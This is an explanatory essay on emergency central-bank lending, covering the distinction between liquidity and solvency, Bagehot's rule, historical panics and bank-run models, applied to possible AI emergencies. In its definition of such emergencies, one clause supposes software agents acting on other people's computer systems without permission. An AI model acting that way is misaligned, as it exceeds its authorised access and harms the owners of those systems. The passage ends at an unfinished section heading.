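# Liquidity and solvency in AI emergencies: what emergency lending can and cannot stop

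## Running short of cash and owing more than one owns

Liquidity is the ability to pay what is due now, in cash or by borrowing. Solvency is owning assets worth more than one's debts, at the value those assets have without a forced sale. Central banks rely on this distinction when they respond to financial panics. A central bank issues a country's money and keeps the accounts of its commercial banks, so it can supply the cash that a sound bank's frightened creditors demand. It has no comparable power to replace what a bank has lost on bad loans. A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends in a crisis when nobody else will. The rules for such lending come from nineteenth-century Britain, and economists still argue about their intended meaning. The distinction between liquidity and solvency also matters in emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI),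 where some of the damage may come from a shortage of cash and some from losses unrelated to it.

### Four banks on paper

A firm's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes, and its net worth is the first total minus the second. The table below shows four invented banks. Each owes its depositors 95, of which they want 30 today, and none of the banks can borrow. The table lists loans at the amount the bank will collect if it waits for borrowers to repay.

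| Bank | Cash | Loans to customers | Total assets | Owed to depositors | Net worth | Can it pay 30 today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 70 | 110 | 95 | +15 | Yes |
| Birch | 10 | 100 | 110 | 95 | +15 | No, short by 20 |
| Cedar | 40 | 50 | 90 | 95 | −5 | Yes |
| Elm | 10 | 80 | 90 | 95 | −5 | No, short by 20 |

Birch is solvent but illiquid. It owns more than it owes, but most of its assets are loans that customers will repay over years. Cedar owes more than it owns, so it is insolvent, but it is liquid because it can pay everyone who asks for their money this morning. It may continue this way for a long time if new deposits replace the ones that leave.

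Suppose a lender now advances 20 to each of the two banks that are short of cash. Birch pays its depositors and is left with loans worth 100 against debts of 85. Its net worth is still 15, and it can repay the lender as its borrowers repay their loans. Elm also pays its depositors, but it is left with loans worth 80 against debts of 85, so its net worth is still minus 5. The advance let Elm meet that day's withdrawals but did not reduce its loss, though it may have changed who will bear it.

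A shortage of cash can make a solvent firm insolvent. If nobody lends to Birch, it has to sell some of its loans by tonight in a fire sale, which is a forced, hurried sale at a price below what the asset would yield if held. If buyers offer half of what the loans are worth, Birch must sell loans worth 40 to raise 20. It was solvent that morning, but it ends the day insolvent, with no cash, loans worth 60 and debts of 65. This is one reason officials have such trouble telling a shortage of cash from insolvency during a crisis.

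### Runs, collateral and haircuts

When depositors all demand their money at once, the cause is usually a run, in which creditors rush to withdraw first because each expects the others to rush. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2012), in *Bagehot for Beginners*, relay an explanation from the economist Charles Goodhart. Banks fund long-term projects with deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment, and a deposit of 100 is a claim to exactly 100 whatever happens to the bank's assets. If those assets lose value, the loss is therefore not shared evenly among depositors. Those who withdraw early are paid in full while latecomers may get nothing, so each has reason to hurry even though the rush harms them as a group.

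A lender who steps in at such a moment will want collateral, which is property the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay. The haircut is the percentage by which the loan falls short of the collateral's value. If a bank pledges bonds worth 40 and receives 30, the haircut is 25 percent, and the bonds could lose a quarter of their price before the lender lost anything. Central banks were lending this way in the mid-nineteenth century. Bignon and colleagues describe how they could take haircuts so large that a default would leave them with almost no exposure.

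### Thornton and the panic of 1797

Britain in the 1790s had many small country banks, which issued their own notes and owed gold to anyone who presented them. They kept funds with London banks, which settled their debts to one another in Bank of England notes. The Bank of England was a private company that held the nation's main stock of gold. In 1797, fear of a French invasion brought down several country banks in the north. People everywhere wanted gold in place of paper, and Parliament had to direct the Bank to stop paying out gold for its notes. The Bank did not resume payment until 1821.

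Henry Thornton, a banker and member of Parliament, wrote *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802) in reaction to that suspension. He argued that the Bank of England should lend more when it saw trouble coming, although an ordinary bank would sensibly lend less and hoard cash. The Bank's own notes were what everybody else was short of, he reasoned, and a sudden shortage of money would stop factories as well as banks.

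Thornton wanted a middle course, in a passage quoted in Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* (1989). Relief should be neither "so prompt and liberal" that reckless bankers escape the results of their recklessness, nor "so scanty and slow" that the general public suffers with them. Economists now call the first worry moral hazard, the tendency of people who expect a rescue to take more risk. Thornton also warned that the interests of the general public "are sure to be pleaded by every distressed person whose affairs are large".

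### The failure of Overend Gurney

By the 1860s the London money market relied on bills of exchange. A bill was a written obligation to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date, often three months away. Its holder could sell it early for slightly less than its face value, which bankers called discounting. Overend Gurney was the largest of the discount houses, the firms that bought and sold these bills. It had moved from that trade into ordinary lending. *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016) attributes the firm's failure to this move, citing poor lending practices and weak risk control.

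Overend & Gurney closed on 10 May 1866. In a notice on its door, reproduced in MoneyWeek's *How the Victorian Black Friday shaped modern central banking*, the firm blamed "a severe run on our deposits and resources". That wording implies that it had only run out of cash. Schneider, in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, calls the same event an insolvency. The account of the firm's bad lending supports her, because the firm had already lost the money before the run.

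Sowerbutts and colleagues recount that the Bank of England refused to help Overend Gurney and instead ran down its own reserves to lend to the banks and brokers it thought viable. One obstacle was the Bank Charter Act of 1844, which required gold behind every additional note the Bank issued. The Bank's Governors asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer for an indemnity to issue notes without that backing. In *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, Lewis (2016) credits his reply, and the policy that followed from it, with resolving the crisis. The government had already suspended the Act in the crises of 1847 and 1857.

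The Bank had been growing more generous for twenty years. Bignon and colleagues found in its registers that it rejected 16 percent of discount applications in October 1847, the worst month of that crisis, 7 percent in November 1857 and 3.5 percent in May 1866. Rejection rates alone are weak evidence, since merchants who expect a refusal may not apply, so the three historians also compared the Bank's interest rate with the market rate. In 1847 the market rate was higher. Nobody would borrow at that rate if the Bank would lend to them for less, so the Bank must have been turning borrowers away. The historians found no such gap in 1866.

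### What Bagehot asked for

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, turned this practice into a doctrine in *Lombard Street* (1873). Chapter 7 reprints a statement about 1866 in which the Bank said it had lent half its reserves before the Chancellor "was perhaps out of his bed" and had refused nobody who offered proper security. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept such lending as a standing duty and to announce this in advance. Thomson Hankey, a former governor of the Bank, called the idea "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in Britain, because banks that could count on such help would stop keeping adequate reserves.

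The doctrine set conditions on lending. In a passage that Humphrey quotes, Bagehot wrote that in a panic the holders of the reserve must lend "to 'this man and that man,' whenever the security is good". He meant good in ordinary times, so a sound bond still qualified if its price had collapsed during the panic. He thought the Bank could refuse bad bills without making the panic worse, since those who had nothing better to offer were "a feeble minority". He also wanted the Bank to charge a very high rate of interest and to raise it early.

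Modern summaries usually give Bagehot's rule as lending freely, at a penalty rate and on good collateral, to banks that are illiquid but not insolvent. Parts of this are not in his book. Bignon and colleagues point out that he never numbered his principles or wrote "penalty rate". The book also doesn't use the phrase "lender of last resort". Francis Baring had called the Bank of England the "dernier resort" in 1797, but *Last-Resort Lending* (Lacker 2024) traces the English expression to the economist Ralph Hawtrey in 1932.

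Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, searched Bagehot's articles as well as the book and did not strictly find the instruction to lend to the illiquid and not to the insolvent. He found a concern with the quality of the pledge instead. Testing a bank's solvency and testing its security can give different results. Elm, in the table above, is insolvent, but if 30 of its 80 in loans are claims on the government, it can pledge those and pass a test of good security. Birch might fail the same test if all its loans went to local shopkeepers unknown in the capital. A lender that looks only at the pledge protects itself but may keep an insolvent bank open for a while. When that bank closes, the lender will already own the best assets, and the other creditors will divide what is left.

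Bagehot did, however, write that free lending would calm "the solvent merchants and bankers", and he called the people worth protecting "sound". Humphrey takes this as a flat refusal to help insolvent banks, and Lacker likewise restates the rule as one for "any solvent borrower". But Bagehot explained that by sound people he meant "the people who have good security to offer". He seems to have assumed that requiring good security would separate sound borrowers from unsound ones, so the lender had no need to examine anyone's whole balance sheet. The modern formula is therefore a fair account of whom he hoped to help, but its solvency test is largely a later invention. He told the Bank to check the security, which is much easier to do in an afternoon.

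### What the high rate was for

Bagehot wanted a high rate on emergency loans as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", to deter healthy but nervous banks from borrowing just in case. Many economists have instead explained the rate as a deterrent to recklessness, since banks will take care not to need emergency money if it is expensive. Le Maux notes that Bagehot mentioned moral hazard only in passing and never tied it to the rate. Bignon and colleagues extend Bagehot's reasoning: bankers know a lot about one another, and a high rate at the Bank pushes them to keep lending among themselves using that knowledge, whereas a low rate would let them all rely on the central bank. Bignon and colleagues also find that the Bank's stock of problem bills shrank in the years when its emergency lending grew, which counts against Hankey's argument that such lending encourages recklessness.

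Another reason for charging a high rate mostly no longer applies. Britain was on the gold standard, and gold could drain abroad while frightened depositors were also demanding it at home. A high rate drew gold back from abroad. Laidler, in *Two Views of the Lender of Last Resort* (2002), shows that Bagehot was writing about this double drain in one of his best-known passages, which recommends very large loans at very high rates. Mehrling (2024), in *Bagehot's Classical Money View*, goes further and reads most of *Lombard Street* as a case for reforming the Bank of England, then governed by merchants taking turns in office, so that it could serve as central bank to the world. On this reading, Bagehot expected competent managers to arrive at his famous rule by themselves.

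Not everyone in Britain agreed that the rate should be high. The economist Thomas Tooke, writing before Bagehot's book, favoured a moderate one, and Le Maux largely agrees with him. A very high rate pushes down the price of securities, which weakens the solvent banks that hold them, and it does not revive lending between banks if those with spare cash are too frightened to lend at any interest rate. This seems a strong objection to making the high rate a permanent part of the rule, though it does not affect the requirement for good collateral.

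### A market or a firm

The historians also disagree about what the lending was meant to protect. Laidler thinks Thornton was concerned with the quantity of money in circulation, and Bagehot with the supply of credit on which English trade had come to depend. Lacker thinks both men were concerned with money. He argues that the Bank lent only to get its notes into people's hands, and could have bought government debt instead if that had not been so delicate a matter between the Bank and Parliament. He concludes that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could not properly cite Thornton and Bagehot to justify its emergency programmes of 2007 to 2009. Bagehot writes so often of credit and confidence that his language supports Laidler's reading. But Lacker can point to Bagehot's remark that the amount lent mattered more than the kind of security, so long as the security was good.

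On either reading, the aim was to support a whole market, and a firm in trouble had no claim of its own. But Bagehot also wrote that in a panic "the best way to prevent the derivative failures is to arrest the primary failure", which sounds like advice to rescue the first firm to fall. Humphrey reads it as a call to supply cash to the market in general. The sentence alone does not settle the matter, but the events of 1866 support Humphrey's reading. The Bank let Overend Gurney fail and lent to those around it, and Bagehot thought the Bank had acted in the best way. He also had a low opinion of the firm's last owners, whom he described, in words that Laidler quotes, as men "whose folly surpassed the usual limit of imaginable incapacity".

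### What counts as an AI emergency

These writers had only banks and merchants in mind, so applying their distinction to AI requires defining an AI emergency. Here, the term means a fast-moving event, caused by or centred on AI systems or the companies that build them, in which authorities must act before the facts are settled.

The definition covers events that have little else in common. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may suddenly lose all its investors and lenders even though none of its models has malfunctioned. Thieves may copy a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow anyone who has them to run it. Software agents may start acting on other people's computer systems without permission, or somebody may release a pathogen that an AI system helped to design.

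The Bank of England faced the condition about unsettled facts in May 1866, when it lent half its reserves within hours. It could not have inspected the books of everyone who came, but it could inspect the collateral they offered. Officials dealing with an AI company may not know whether it is short of cash or insolvent, and after a theft or an incident with a rogue agent, they may not know the extent of the damage for days. A slow change, such as the loss of jobs to automation, falls outside the definition however large it becomes, because officials have time to find out what is happening before deciding what to do. The definition also excludes the failure of an ordinary bank that uses AI for its paperwork.

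## Why a central bank's money can stop a run

Bagehot knew from experience that lending freely could end a panic, but he had no formal account of why depositors would together ruin a sound bank. Economists had none for another century, until Diamond and Dybvig (1983) provided one in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Their model reduces a bank to its promise to pay on demand.

The model has three dates. Each person deposits 1 at the first date, and the bank invests the money in a project that yields R, which is more than 1, at the last date. If the bank stops the project at the middle date, it recovers only the 1 it put in. At the middle date some depositors discover that they need their money immediately. The others can wait, and no outsider can tell the two groups apart. The bank pays a fixed sum, r1, to anyone who withdraws at the middle date, and the remaining depositors share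 whatever is left at the last date. The bank sets r1 somewhat above 1, so those who need their money early get part of the project's profit, and depositors in effect insure one another against that need.

An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone, given what everyone else is doing. This bank has two, and which one occurs depends on what depositors expect. If they expect only those in need to withdraw, the patient depositors gain by waiting. But suppose r1 is 1.2 and they expect everyone to withdraw. The bank can raise only 1 per depositor by stopping the project, so one depositor in six will get nothing, and a patient depositor does better to withdraw too.

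Diamond and Dybvig show that a run is possible whenever r1 exceeds 1. A bank could rule runs out by paying exactly 1, but its customers would then do no better than by owning the project directly. The risk of a run therefore comes from the service the bank provides, which rests on what Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, calls a "mismatch of liquidity" between deposits and loans. Almost anything can set off a run, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, or something unrelated to the bank's health, such as sunspots, the economists' stock example.

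In an older account of runs, from 1911, the economist Irving Fisher described depositors who hurry to withdraw because the bank's assets have already lost value and no longer cover its debts. Diamond and Dybvig exclude this case by making the project riskless. Their model shows that fear alone can ruin a sound bank, but not how many real panics happened that way.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and loans that will bring in 90 if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only 54 if it sells them at once. It is solvent, since it owns assets worth 110.

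The first 20 of withdrawals come out of cash and do no damage. After that the bank has to sell loans, and each loan worth 1 fetches 54/90, or 0.60. If total withdrawals are w, the bank must raise w − 20, and to do so it gives up loans worth (w − 20)/0.6. It still owes 100 − w to the depositors who waited. They get full payment only if the remaining loans cover that debt:

90 − (w − 20)/0.6 ≥ 100 − w

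Multiplying both sides by 0.6 gives 74 − w ≥ 60 − 0.6w. This simplifies to 14 ≥ 0.4w, so w can be at most 35.

| Withdrawals | Loans sold, at their value if held | Loans left | Still owed | Received per 1 owed by those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 90 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 25 | 65 | 65 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 66.7 | 23.3 | 40 | 0.58 |
| 74 | 90 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

Even if two depositors agree entirely about the quality of the loans, one who expects withdrawals of 30 should stay and one who expects 50 should leave. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls the reward for leaving early a first-mover advantage.

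In a full run, depositors collect a total of 74, and the bank sells its loans for 36 less than they are worth. If the buyers hold the loans until borrowers repay, they gain the 36 that the bank's creditors and owners lose. In Diamond and Dybvig's model the loss is worse, because the bank raises cash by abandoning half-finished projects, and nobody gets what those projects would have produced.

The bank could defend itself without outside help by refusing all withdrawals beyond 35. Anyone who waited would then be sure of full payment and would have no reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig find that this works perfectly if the bank knows in advance how many customers really need their money. If it doesn't know, the bank will turn some of those customers away.

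### Lending against the loans

Now suppose the central bank values the loans at 90 and lends against them at a 10 percent haircut. The bank can borrow up to 81. Together with its cash, this makes 101, enough to pay every depositor. Even if all of them leave, the bank needs to borrow only 80. It later collects 90 from its customers, repays the 80 and has 10 left before interest, equal to its original net worth. That 10 would cover interest of up to 12.5 percent over the life of the loan.

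Once depositors understand this, they have no reason to hurry, because no amount of withdrawals can force a sale. The bank will probably borrow far less than 81.

The result depends heavily on how the central bank values the collateral. If it had used the panic price of 54, the same haircut would have raised 48.6, and the bank would have run out of cash after paying 68.6. This is why Bagehot's instruction to judge security by ordinary times matters. A somewhat larger haircut does limited harm, because the bank still owns the loans it has pledged. At 20 percent it could borrow 72 and pay out 92. The last depositors, still owed 8, would have to wait, but after repaying the 72 the bank would have 18 left from its loans, before interest. Those depositors would lose money only if somebody closed the bank in the meantime and sold the loans in a hurry.

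A commercial bank could in principle make the same loan at a profit, but in a panic its own depositors may come for their cash too. Grossman and Rockoff (2015), in *Fighting the Last War*, point out that a central bank can print as much money as depositors ask for if its paper money has no link to gold. It may worry about inflation, but it can't run out of money. A central bank on the gold standard can run out of gold, and a rumour that its reserves are low may make the panic worse. In 1793 the directors of the Bank of England "caught the panic", as Francis Baring put it, and cut their lending to protect their gold. The government had to step in and lend merchants Exchequer bills on the security of their goods. In 1825 the Bank lent freely in every way it could, and the panic ended after a day or two.

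### How a solvent bank fails for want of cash

Diamond and Dybvig left open which of the two outcomes will occur, and their model has only one bank. Critics of Bagehot later argued that a modern bank can borrow from other banks, so a solvent bank can never be short of cash if this market works well. In 2004 the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives answered with a model that has only one equilibrium and in which a solvent bank may still fail because nobody will lend to it.

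The depositors in this model are large funds without deposit insurance. Each fund manager has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of what the bank's loans will yield and knows that the other managers have estimates of their own. The bank fails if R, the yield on each unit it has lent, is below a threshold R_F:

R_F = R_s × [1 + λ(x − m)/(1 − m)], where R_s = (D − M)/I

D is the amount the bank owes its depositors, M is its cash and I is the amount it has lent. R_s is the yield at which the bank is only just solvent. The share of deposits that managers withdraw early is x, and the share that the bank can pay from cash is m, or M/D. Lambda (λ) measures the cost of a fire sale: to raise 1 in cash, the bank must sell loans that would have yielded 1 + λ. If x is no larger than m, the bank sells no loans and the threshold yield for survival is R_s. Once x exceeds m, each further withdrawal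 raises that threshold.

A manager withdraws if the probability of failure seems higher than a critical level γ (gamma), which is the cost of withdrawing divided by the benefit of being out in time. When private estimates are precise enough relative to public news, every manager follows the same rule and withdraws if his or her own estimate falls below a single cut-off. A manager exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether the others are more or less optimistic. If the estimates are extremely precise, that manager should regard every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that x is large enough to sink the bank must then equal γ, so the bank is on the edge of failure when x is 1 − γ. Putting this value into the formula gives the yield below which the bank fails in equilibrium:

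R* = R_s × [1 + λ(1 − γ − m)/(1 − m)], if 1 − γ is larger than m

Below R_s the bank is insolvent, and above R* it survives. Between the two it is solvent and fails anyway.

The bank in the example fits this framework. If it originally lent 80, R_s is 80/80, or 1, and the actual yield is 90/80, or 1.125. Its cash ratio m is 0.2, and λ is two-thirds because loans worth 90 fetch only 54. Setting R_F equal to 1.125 gives x = 0.35, the same limit as before. If γ is one half, R* is 1.25. Any such bank with loans worth between 80 and 100 would then fail despite being solvent, including the example bank, whose loans are worth 90.

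A central bank can narrow this range by offering a cheaper way to raise cash. Suppose it lends to the bank against its loans at a total interest cost of 5 percent, with a haircut small enough that the bank can borrow what it needs to cover withdrawals. The bank's cost of raising cash falls from two-thirds to 0.05, and the range shrinks to loans worth between 80 and about 81.5. Larger cash reserves would also narrow the range, and would eliminate it once m reaches 1 − γ, but a bank that keeps half its deposits in cash cannot lend much.

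The single equilibrium depends on managers trusting their private estimates. If they all rely on the same public news, there can again be two equilibria. An official announcement about a bank's condition may therefore do harm, because it can give every creditor the same reason to withdraw at once.

### Mississippi in the winter of 1930

None of this proves that emergency lending saves real banks. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) describes two schools of thought about why American banks failed in the 1930s. One, which includes Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, blames panicked withdrawals and the Federal Reserve's reluctance to lend. The other holds that falling prices and defaulting borrowers had made the banks insolvent, so lending could have done little for them. National statistics are poor evidence on this question,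 because the Federal Reserve was reacting to the same events that were causing banks to fail.

Mississippi came close to being an experiment in emergency lending, because the border between two of the Federal Reserve's regional districts ran through the middle of the state. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which covered the south, followed Bagehot and lent quickly to banks during panics. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which covered the north, believed that credit should shrink when business did. It often required a bank to hand over two dollars of its most liquid assets as collateral for each dollar of cash. Both had adopted these policies before the Depression for reasons that had little to do with Mississippi. Banks on either side of the border had the same state laws, the same examiners and mostly the same cotton-growing customers.

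Caldwell and Company of Nashville, the largest financial conglomerate in the South, collapsed in November 1930. Mississippi's banks had no ties to it, and the state stayed calm for six weeks. Then, on 19 December, state officials closed three banks, one of them because of embezzlement. The next day a larger bank turned itself over to the officials after the suspicious death of its president. Runs spread across the state within a week, and 49 institutions closed.

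In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta reserve bank's discount lending to its member banks rose by $2.8 million, while the St. Louis reserve bank's fell by $2.1 million. Richardson and Troost counted the Mississippi banks that suspended business, meaning they shut for at least a day, whether or not they later reopened.

| Year from July to June | Suspended in the Atlanta district | Suspended in the St. Louis district |
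|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% |

In the panic year, 7.1 percent of the southern banks closed for good, compared with 18.6 percent of the northern ones. The large gap disappeared after the St. Louis bank relaxed its policy in July 1931. Northern banks had done better than southern ones in the year before the panic, so it is hard to argue that they had been weaker all along. Atlanta also does not seem to have just delayed the failure of hopeless banks. If it had, many more southern banks should have failed the following year, but the difference was only about three percentage points.

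The two economists also ran a statistical comparison of 318 banks. The result was the same when they controlled for the banks' cash, net worth, size and age and for conditions in their counties, and when they included only a band of counties along the border. In the simplest version, they estimated that 1.74 banks per thousand failed on each day of the crisis, that 2.43 would have failed without Atlanta's help, and that 0.11 would have failed without the panic. They also searched seven newspapers and the regulators' archives for other explanations, but found no local shock, subsidy, or movement of deposits or managers across the border that could explain the gap.

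This evidence is unusually good, although it comes from one panic among small country banks. The effect it shows is limited. Of the banks open in July 1929, 38.7 percent in the Atlanta district had still suspended or closed by mid-1933, compared with 59.2 percent in the St. Louis district. Many of the later failures came from bad loans, and the Atlanta Fed's cash could not make up for those losses.

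### A promise that worked without being used

Atlanta had to deliver cash, but in the summer of 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB), which issues the euro, calmed a market with a promise. Investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly from fear that these countries would leave the euro and repay in a weaker currency. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds rose above 7 percent. Having to borrow at such rates makes a government more likely to default, so the investors' fear was partly self-fulfilling.

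On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September it announced a programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, to buy government bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no limit in advance on the amount, but a country had to accept the conditions of a European rescue programme before the ECB would buy its bonds. The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme, but Spain's ten-year rate was a little above 5 percent by the end of the year and close to 4 percent a year later.

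In the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model, people who trust a government's deposit insurance never run, so the government never has to pay. A private insurer would need large reserves to make the same promise believable, but a government can rely on its power to tax. The European Central Bank could rely on its power to create euros.

The European case is weaker evidence than Mississippi because it has no comparison group. European leaders also agreed that summer on common supervision of banks, and Spain was cutting its deficit. But rates began to fall soon after Draghi spoke, well before these measures could have had much effect, and some of the Federal Reserve's announcements in 2020 drew a similar response. Draghi's promise probably caused much of the fall.

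### When a guarantee does more than a loan

A guarantee, which the press usually calls a backstop, is a promise to pay a creditor if the borrower does not. If a government guaranteed all 100 of deposits in the example bank, the bank could keep its cash and loans. The government would pay nothing as long as the loans brought in at least 80, and would cover the shortfall if they brought in less.

A guarantee is most clearly better than a loan when creditors doubt that the bank is solvent. Lending against collateral leaves less for the other creditors, so those who expect to be paid last still have a strong reason to withdraw. A guarantee removes that reason, whatever they believe about the bank's assets.

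Diamond and Dybvig find that a lender of last resort and deposit insurance have the same effect in their model, but only because the assets carry no risk. With risky assets, a lender that must rescue every bank encourages all of them to gamble. But if it may refuse, depositors can run because they doubt it will help. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve had this discretion and allowed little lending. Deposit insurance commits the government in advance to pay depositors, and the law can still punish a failed bank's owners and managers.

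The Bank of England used a guarantee to prevent a panic in 1890. Baring Brothers, a leading merchant bank, held many Latin American bonds that nobody would buy after a crash in Argentina. Grossman and Rockoff recount that the Bank first ordered an audit to find out whether Barings' assets would cover its debts if there was time to sell them properly. The auditors thought they would, so the Bank's governor, William Lidderdale, pledged £1 million from the Bank to a fund that would cover any shortfall. He persuaded other institutions to contribute, and threatened some of them. The fund was fully subscribed before the public heard of the trouble, and no panic followed.

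Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, proposes a standing power of this kind for the United States. The Treasury Secretary could guarantee whatever debts are at the centre of a panic, including those of firms that are not banks. Judge argues that creditors often run for good reason and that officials seldom understand the underlying problem when a crisis begins. A guarantee can stop a run whatever caused it, which gives officials time to find the losses and decide who will bear them. To keep officials from putting off that decision, all the guarantees would expire two years after the Secretary first used the power.

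In a published reply, *FEMA for Finance*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2019) accept much of this. They agree that the Federal Reserve can support only solvent firms, and note that deposit insurance covers little more than half of American bank deposits. They also think an elected government has a better claim than central bankers to decide who gets rescued. They worry mainly about what happens before and after the crisis. Banks that expect a guarantee will take more risk, and politicians may see it as a substitute for making banks hold enough capital. When the guarantor supports an insolvent firm, short-term creditors can leave with full payment while long-term creditors rank behind the government for repayment. They also distrust the two-year limit. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still had it more than ten years later.

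Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would therefore reserve guarantees for threats from outside the financial system, such as war or a cyber-attack. Banks do not cause these events by lending recklessly, so a promise of help should do less to encourage such lending. This rule is sensible, but it would be hard to keep in a crisis that began inside the system and threatened to bring the whole system down. They concede that no government can credibly promise to withhold help in such a case.

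But a guarantee does not replace lending. A depositor who must pay wages today needs cash, even if the deposit is safe, and the bank may have to borrow to meet the withdrawal. The guarantor also takes on the risk that the bank's assets turn out to be worth less than its debts, a risk that a lender with good collateral avoids.

### What the remedy depends on

These models and cases have several conditions in common, and emergency money can fail if any one of them is missing.

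1. The flight itself causes the loss. The example bank can pay everyone if its depositors stay, and it fails only because they leave. If the damage has another cause, it will still be there after the depositors have calmed down.

2. The assets survive. A loan from the central bank buys time for borrowers to repay, which is useless if they have gone bankrupt meanwhile. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, money that arrives after the bank has stopped its projects comes too late to save what they would have produced.

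3. What people demand is money. A depositor who walks out with 100 in banknotes has received everything the bank owed. Someone who wants grain after a failed harvest has a different problem, and printing notes does not produce more grain.

4. The lender can create the money without practical limit and in time. The Bank of England could not create gold in 1793, and a central bank today cannot create another country's currency. A finance ministry may need its legislature's approval. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz observe that a Treasury guarantee is only as believable as Congress's willingness to pay for it. Speed matters as much as quantity, because a run can empty a bank within days.

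5. The borrower can repay the loan. The example bank borrows 80 against loans that will bring in 90, so the central bank gets its money back with interest. If those loans were going to bring in only 70, the central bank would be 10 short.

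## Telling an illiquid borrower from an insolvent one in a crisis

The example bank could safely borrow 80 because its loans were going to bring in 90. Suppose they will bring in only 70. With its 20 in cash, the bank has assets of 90 against debts of 100, so it is insolvent. A central bank that mistakes it for a solvent bank short of cash, and lends against the loans at the same 10 percent haircut, will advance 63.

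With the central bank's 63 and its own cash, the bank can now pay the first 83 of withdrawals in full. When the bank's loans are repaid, the central bank takes back its 63. That leaves 7, before interest, for depositors who are still owed 17. If the authorities had closed the bank and waited for its loans to be repaid, every depositor would have received 90 percent. The table also shows a run without any help, in which the bank sells its loans for 60 percent of their value.

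| | Deposits paid in full | What the rest receive | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without help | First 62 | Nothing on 38 | 62 |
| Emergency loan of 63 | First 83 | 7 on 17, or 41% | 90 |
| Orderly wind-down | None | 90 on 100, or 90% | 90 |

The loan prevents a fire sale that would have wasted 28, but the bank was 10 short before the run and is still 10 short afterwards. In a wind-down, all the depositors would share that loss, whereas with the emergency loan it falls entirely on the last 17.

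Emergency lending also fails to calm these depositors. If they withdraw w, between 20 and 83, the bank borrows w − 20. After repaying the central bank, it has 90 − w left for the remaining depositors, who are owed 100 − w. They get 80 percent of what they are owed if withdrawals reach 50, and 67 percent if withdrawals reach 70. The solvent bank would have 110 − w left to pay the same 100 − w, which is always enough, so the loan removes the reason to run. At the insolvent bank, depositors still have a reason to run, and it gets stronger with every withdrawal.

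The loss can also grow while the bank stays open. Its owners have nothing left to lose and would keep any winnings, so they may gamble. If the loans shrink from 70 to 63 in the meantime, the central bank still gets its money back and the last 17 get nothing.

### Guessing what the loans are worth

An official can read a bank's debts from its records, but its assets are harder to value. The example bank is solvent if its loans will bring in at least 80. An examiner whose estimates may be off by an eighth in either direction could arrive at 78.75 whether the loans are good and worth 90 or bad and worth 70. Market prices may not help either. An offer of 54 could come from a buyer who thinks the loans are worth 90 and wants a 40 percent discount, or from one who thinks they are worth 70 and wants a 23 percent discount.

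Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, calls it a myth that a central bank can generally tell illiquidity from insolvency. He argues that modern banks borrow from one another every day and prefer this to asking the central bank, which may charge more and whose help may damage their reputation. A bank therefore asks the central bank only when it is running out of good collateral and other banks will not lend to it unsecured because they have some doubt about its solvency. So almost every request for help comes with "at least a whiff of suspicion of insolvency", and the central bank can't find out in the time available whether the suspicion is right.

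Goodhart expects the central bank to know the borrowing bank's reputation, and it may be able to get a quick market value for the securities that bank trades. But prices are volatile in a crisis, and complicated derivatives are hard to value even in calm markets. He still thinks the central bank should refuse applicants that are plainly bad, and his point concerns the less clear cases.

Goodhart's best example of a pure liquidity problem is the Bank of New York, a large dealer in US government bonds. On 20 November 1985 its computer kept paying for bonds the bank had bought but could not accept payment for bonds it had sold. The bank was obviously solvent, and other banks had the cash it lacked. But the sum was too large for any one of them to lend, and arranging a joint loan would have taken too long, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money overnight. Goodhart treats the case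 as an exception, because a large bank that runs short of cash is usually suspected of being insolvent.

Illiquid and insolvent borrowers are harder to tell apart because "solvency" has more than one meaning. A bank's accounts can show that it owes more than it owns even though a buyer would still pay something for its customers and name. *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard* (Goodhart, 2017) calls the definition fuzzy and adds that lenders' doubts about a borrower may or may not prove well founded.

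Bagehot's test lets the lender avoid this problem by judging the security rather than the borrower. Goodhart explains that if a merchant's bill was good, the merchant would pay the Bank of England whatever had since happened to the bank that brought it in. The insolvent bank in the example would also pass this test.

Goodhart concludes that, since the central bank can rarely rule out insolvency, lending to a single bank usually means risking a loss, and somebody has to decide who will bear it. He argues that a central bank can carry a small loss on its own books but needs the government for a large one, and that the government will then decide how to handle the crisis. This seems right, and it means the decision to lend is seldom as technical as officials like to present it.

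### The case for leaving single banks to the market

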